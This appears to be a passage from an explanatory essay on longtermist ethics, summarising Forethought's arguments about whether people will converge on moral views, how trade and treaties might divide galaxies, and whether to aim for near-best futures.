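Idris and Petra are in the bottom row. Peace, swaps and better technology can all raise their scores. But each galaxy still holds either monuments or blissful minds, and if neither is worth much, even a perfect bargain between Idris and Petra won't produce much of value.

### Why most people might never agree

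The most hopeful possibility is what Forethought calls widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about.

The motivation has to be a desire to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Idris wants happy minds because he thinks happiness is best. Suppose he learned that something else was better. If he changed his plans, he wanted the good *de dicto*. If he went on making happy minds, he only ever wanted happy minds, which is called wanting the good *de re*. A society of people who wanted the good only *de re* would have no reason to correct its moral mistakes.

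If convergence of the first kind were likely, it would matter much less who held power, because even a world dictator would probably work out what was best and do it. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts believed this.

People already agree about many things, but some do so for practical reasons. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which had been a defining practice of the church. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Someone who owned a galaxy and needed nothing from the neighbours would feel much less pressure of this kind.

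Forethought describes moral reflection as a partly random walk from a shared starting point. In its simple model, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting, so reflecting for a hundred times as long leaves them ten times as far apart on average. The model assumes that reflection doesn't pull people towards any particular view, and those who expect convergence reject that assumption.

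They can point to the past few centuries, in which attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved in much of the world. But this could have happened without people getting better at ethics. Liberal countries might have happened to industrialise first and win the big wars. Liberal values may suit economies that rely on human labour, which AI could replace. Or trade and the fear of war may have rewarded countries for thinking alike. We also judge the past by the values we inherited from it, so history would look like progress whichever way it had gone.

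It isn't clear that values are converging. A 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev found that over 40 years, views in Western countries on matters such as divorce and homosexuality had moved further from those in the rest of the world. Forethought cites the study but hasn't checked it.

Much past progress also came from people who demanded better treatment for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, however badly people treat them.

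### Whether moral truth would help

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, people who reflect well are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But Forethought expects the moral truth to strike most people as very strange. Suppose the best use of a galaxy turned out to be creating a kind of experience that no human could have. Marta might accept this and still want her comfortable life near home.

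Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. Internalists think anyone who really believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat averse to stealing. If so, people who suspect that acting on the moral truth would require large sacrifices have a reason not to learn it, which may be why many dislike lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and feel no aversion to it. If so, a whole society could learn the moral truth and not act on it.

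Anti-realists think there are no such independent moral truths. On the simplest subjectivism, one future is better than another, from your point of view, if you prefer it. People prefer different things, including their own survival, so society can't come to hold a view that matches everyone's preferences. A more careful subjectivist might say that the better future is the one you would prefer after learning the facts and thinking hard.

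But people would also have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they were willing to move from their present views. If there is no objectively correct way to make these choices, there is little reason to expect two people to make them the same way.

Forethought calls such open choices free parameters, and finds them even among people who accept the same theory. Idris and a friend who shared his utilitarian aims would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical systems can feel it, and which experiences contain the most of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a terrible thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and concluded that they share no distinctive quality.

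With enough open questions, even similar people will probably disagree on some. If Idris and his friend had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would agree on all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. That would matter little if one different answer only slightly reduced the value of the friend's galaxies to Idris. But if the best use of a galaxy is far better than nearly all the others, one different answer could make them almost worthless to him.

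### Reasons to expect more agreement

Better information should settle some disputes. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may have the same values and differ only about what would happen if it were legal. AI advisers could work out whose prediction was right, and could point out mistakes in reasoning. They might also be much better at philosophy than people are. Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that even our most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of doing philosophy at all. Very capable AI might simulate what each person would think after millions of years of reflection, from many different starting points.

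Forethought agrees that AI will make people much better at reflecting, but doubts that most would act on the results. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and Petra might ask her AI how to build better monuments but never whether to build them. Even people who learn what they would value after reflection may not care. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after endless reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present.

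Some disagreements would also remain even with perfect information. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that reasonable people can disagree about which facts matter. Idris and Wen could know all the same facts about a galaxy, and Wen would still care a great deal that nobody has ever touched it, while Idris would not care at all.

Language models offer a small test of whether discussion brings values together. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated everyday moral dilemmas while researchers tracked which of 48 values the models cited. When two models came to agree about who was to blame, they also cited more similar values. But the format of the debate affected the verdicts, so agreement may depend partly on format. Unlike Petra, who would lose her monuments, the models also had nothing to lose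 by giving way.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is more hopeful about moral agreement between humans and AIs. It describes moral reflection as testing judgments against reasons, counterexamples and the need for consistency. If universal moral truths exist, humans and AIs that can both reflect this way might agree on some of them, such as that cruelty is wrong. That would help a lot in drafting a treaty, but it would not settle what to do with 20 billion galaxies.

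Anti-realists have suggested other routes to agreement. One is that everyone might come to value whichever experiences most attract the people having them. Forethought replies that people already value experiences that don't attract them, such as doing something that frightens them, and that sad films and hard exercise appeal to some people and repel others. Some readers expect that after reflection they would just want other people to get what those people want. But both groups might change enormously along the way, and Forethought compares these readers' hope to that of a six-year-old who is sure of being best friends with a classmate forever.

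Goldstein and Salib argue that avoiding unwelcome moral truths puts people at a disadvantage. Someone who retreats to the desert to protect their beliefs may die there without passing them on. Someone who preaches to everyone will win converts, but each conversation may also change the preacher's mind. So if open discussion favours true ideas over ideas that merely spread well, moral views should improve. Goldstein and Salib note that Mill, Dewey and Habermas all thought liberal institutions help by making citizens argue with people who disagree with them.

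The condition about true ideas is demanding. In a discussion under MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), an online summary of their essay, one reader thought that a few people who sought the truth could slowly pull everyone else along over many generations. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread better than good ones, even among people with excellent reasoning. The reader answered that the truth-seekers would still have some influence even if truth made an idea no more likely to spread.

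That may be right, but it relies on people having many generations to argue before they make the big decisions. Isolation could also become easy. Petra could move to a distant galaxy with AIs that supplied everything she needed, and her beliefs would survive there unchallenged. The argument from competition is strongest while people still depend on one another, which is another reason to have the discussion before dividing up space.

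### The people who have to be at the table

If most people never agree on what is right, Forethought relies on a minority converging on the correct moral view and then trading with everyone else. That minority needs resources to trade with, and it may not have them if a few people hold most of the power.

The suggested floor of one person in a million would be about 8,000 people today. If everyone owned an equal share of the reachable galaxies, those 8,000 people would own 20,000 galaxies. That is plenty if the correct moral view is satiable, but if it is linear, that share would yield only a millionth of the possible value.

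These 8,000 people could buy more galaxies from people like Marta, but so could Petra. If one person in ten has linear wants, the 8,000 might end up with about 200,000 galaxies, for a score of 0.001 out of 100. To do much better, they would need either most of their rivals to lose interest in distant galaxies or a hybrid good that the other owners could provide while giving up almost nothing. The floor is the smallest the minority could be in favourable conditions, and in most conditions the minority would have to be larger.

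### When nobody aims at the good

Forethought also considers whether people could reach a mostly-great future without anyone trying to. This would be a remarkable coincidence unless something linked what people wanted to what was good. Such links exist. A ship's crew who care only about their pay will still sail to the right island if they get paid only when they reach it. Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, and people who mostly wanted money for themselves and their families have made the world much richer.

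Self-interest would be strongly linked to the correct moral view if that view valued only good experiences and people could recognise these by having them. Everyone seeking the best life for themselves would then be seeking the same thing. But humans might be unable to have the best experiences without ceasing to be human, just as a bat couldn't understand a human life without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interested people would have no reason to create such experiences for someone else. They would also have little reason to create extra happy people, and might create digital servants with miserable lives.

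People would produce some good things as by-products. Almost any large project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be valuable in themselves. But people who want something only as a means usually produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake. Someone who reads to be well informed, for example, will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

Goldstein and Salib think markets and democratic government raise welfare as a by-product, even when people are selfish, so their case for liberal institutions doesn't depend on moral progress. They reject the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's assumption that a good future needs at least some people with power who care about good things. But they acknowledge that the economic theorems they rely on define welfare as people getting what they prefer. They agree that locking in the wrong values might be more worrying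 if welfare instead consists of pleasure, art or friendship.

Markets also respond only to people who can pay. Nobody can pay for their own creation, so if creating happy minds is good, selfish people will probably create too few of them.

### If there is no single correct view

Readers who reject the idea of a correct view could define success as a future that serves each person's own considered view well. This standard fits the first question about the deal between Marta, Idris and Wen, whether most of them would score it at 50 or more.

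People who disagree about morality could each get a great future by their own standards through trade if their views are easy to satisfy. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who needs only their own neighbourhood to be as they want it and the rest of the universe to be free of anything repugnant. Another person may want something that everyone else can easily provide. Forethought accepts that some subjectivists may have such easily satisfied views, but doubts that many of its readers do. It also thinks that most people today probably couldn't rank futures on a consistent scale.

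Idris has more to worry about, because if reflection led him to a view that nobody else shared, his equal share of the reachable galaxies would be about two and a half. He might buy many more from people like Marta, but he would have to compete with everyone else who wanted them. If ten people with unrelated linear views split the galaxies evenly, each would score 10 unless they found a good hybrid. So Idris still needs allies, for the same reason supporters of a correct view would need one another.

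Wen and Idris can't both do very well, because she loses every galaxy he fills. The most they can both get is 50. A society of these three could meet the standard but fail it if a few more people like them joined.

### Treaties and shared principles

A deal over galaxies has to last a very long time, so it matters why people keep it. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished two reasons in a 1987 article and in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. In his example, Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. When they tolerated each other, they did so because neither side could win. Rawls called such an arrangement a modus vivendi, and it lasts only as long as the balance of power does.

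In an overlapping consensus, people support the same political principles for their own moral reasons. A believer might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Each would still support it if their side became strong enough to abolish it. They don't have to agree about religion or the best use of a galaxy, so an overlapping consensus takes far less agreement than the convergence that Forethought thinks unlikely.

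A treaty that Petra keeps only out of fear is a modus vivendi, and she would break it once she was stronger. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and an AI enforcer that no party could override might solve it.

An enforced treaty could be enough for a simple division of galaxies. It would work less well for a ban on threats or cruelty, because somebody has to judge what Marta would have done if Wen couldn't pay her, or whether a new kind of mind is suffering. People who supported the ban on principle could use that principle to argue about how to extend it, but people who had only signed a treaty would each push for the reading that suited them. Minds created later would not have signed it. So a lasting settlement probably needs a narrow overlapping consensus on how to treat one another, as well as an enforced treaty about who owns what. Rawls thought that people could start with a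 modus vivendi and come to support its principles after living under them.

*Societal and technological progress* (2025) requires less agreement. It rejects the "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that people would agree if they reasoned together for long enough. It compares social progress to sewing a huge quilt of many colours, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. This approach suits Marta, Idris and Wen, who want different things in different places. But if the owner of one patch tortured minds there, the neighbours would have to tolerate it or impose a principle that the owner rejected.

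### What to aim for

MacAskill's estimate that a surviving humanity will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of what is possible rests heavily on the chance of partial convergence followed by trade. In his summary with Moorhouse, he gives that chance as a good reason to put the figure comfortably above 1 per cent, but only if s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) are set aside. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than a calculation. A 10 per cent chance of a near-perfect future, with a nearly worthless one otherwise, would give the same figure as a certain future with a tenth of the possible value.

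Such low figures change which problems seem largest. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and would then achieve 10 per cent of the value possible. The expected value is therefore 8 per cent. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 per cent. Making the future perfect if humanity survives, without changing the risk of extinction, would raise it to 80 per cent. The second gain is 36 times as large, although nobody knows how to achieve it.

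Pessimism about agreement might also seem to support seizing power, because if nobody else will end up with your values, you can promote them only by controlling more of the future yourself. Forethought replies by comparing what a person could achieve in two worlds.

Suppose people's views never converge, you hold a billionth of all power, and trade gives the future a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all power. Spending your life gaining a hundred times as much power would raise that value to a millionth. Suppose instead that humans, aliens and AIs would largely converge under good conditions. The future is then already worth much more to you. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving future would have 10 per cent of the possible value, you could gain as much expected value by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. Forethought thinks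 a person who devoted their life to this could do better than that, so people should act mostly as if convergence is broad.

This argument doesn't make broad convergence more likely. It also depends on how optimistic you are about changing humanity's chances, and Forethought admits that it fails for people who are already extremely powerful. Someone who held 1 per cent of all power and could double it would gain about a hundredth of all possible value, or 10,000 times as much as the power-seeker above. MacAskill also has a personal reason, which Forethought calls much more debatable. He thinks he is more likely to end up caring about the whole cosmos if views converge, so more is at stake for him in that world.

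Forethought gives little weight to the popular middle position that humans would come to agree with one another about morality but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same specific moral view. If something about the world itself, such as the nature of good experiences, led people to that view, it would probably lead other thinking beings to it too.

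In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, one reader questioned aiming at a narrow target. The reader agreed that near-best futures are rare, but preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse seas. Forethought's analysis implies that the ship will probably miss the island of near-best futures, so the reader suggested improving the ship and heading for better water nearby.

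Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is a rule of thumb for doing the most expected good, and that people should not take every gamble that makes a great future more likely. Handing all power to one person and hoping for the best could be a gamble to avoid. He hoped that the two aims would mostly lead to the same actions, such as preventing concentration of power. MacAskill's own goal is also less specific than the island metaphor suggests. He wants what he calls viatopia, a state in which catastrophe is unlikely, many moral views can flourish, and society can still steer towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be.

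The reader pointed out that the two aims can still conflict. The philosopher Gerald Gaus described cases in which the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal. Suppose a treaty gave everyone alive a life like Marta's, on condition that nobody ever settled another galaxy. Someone who wanted steady improvement would have good reason to sign. Wen would sign at once, but Idris would lose almost everything he hoped for.
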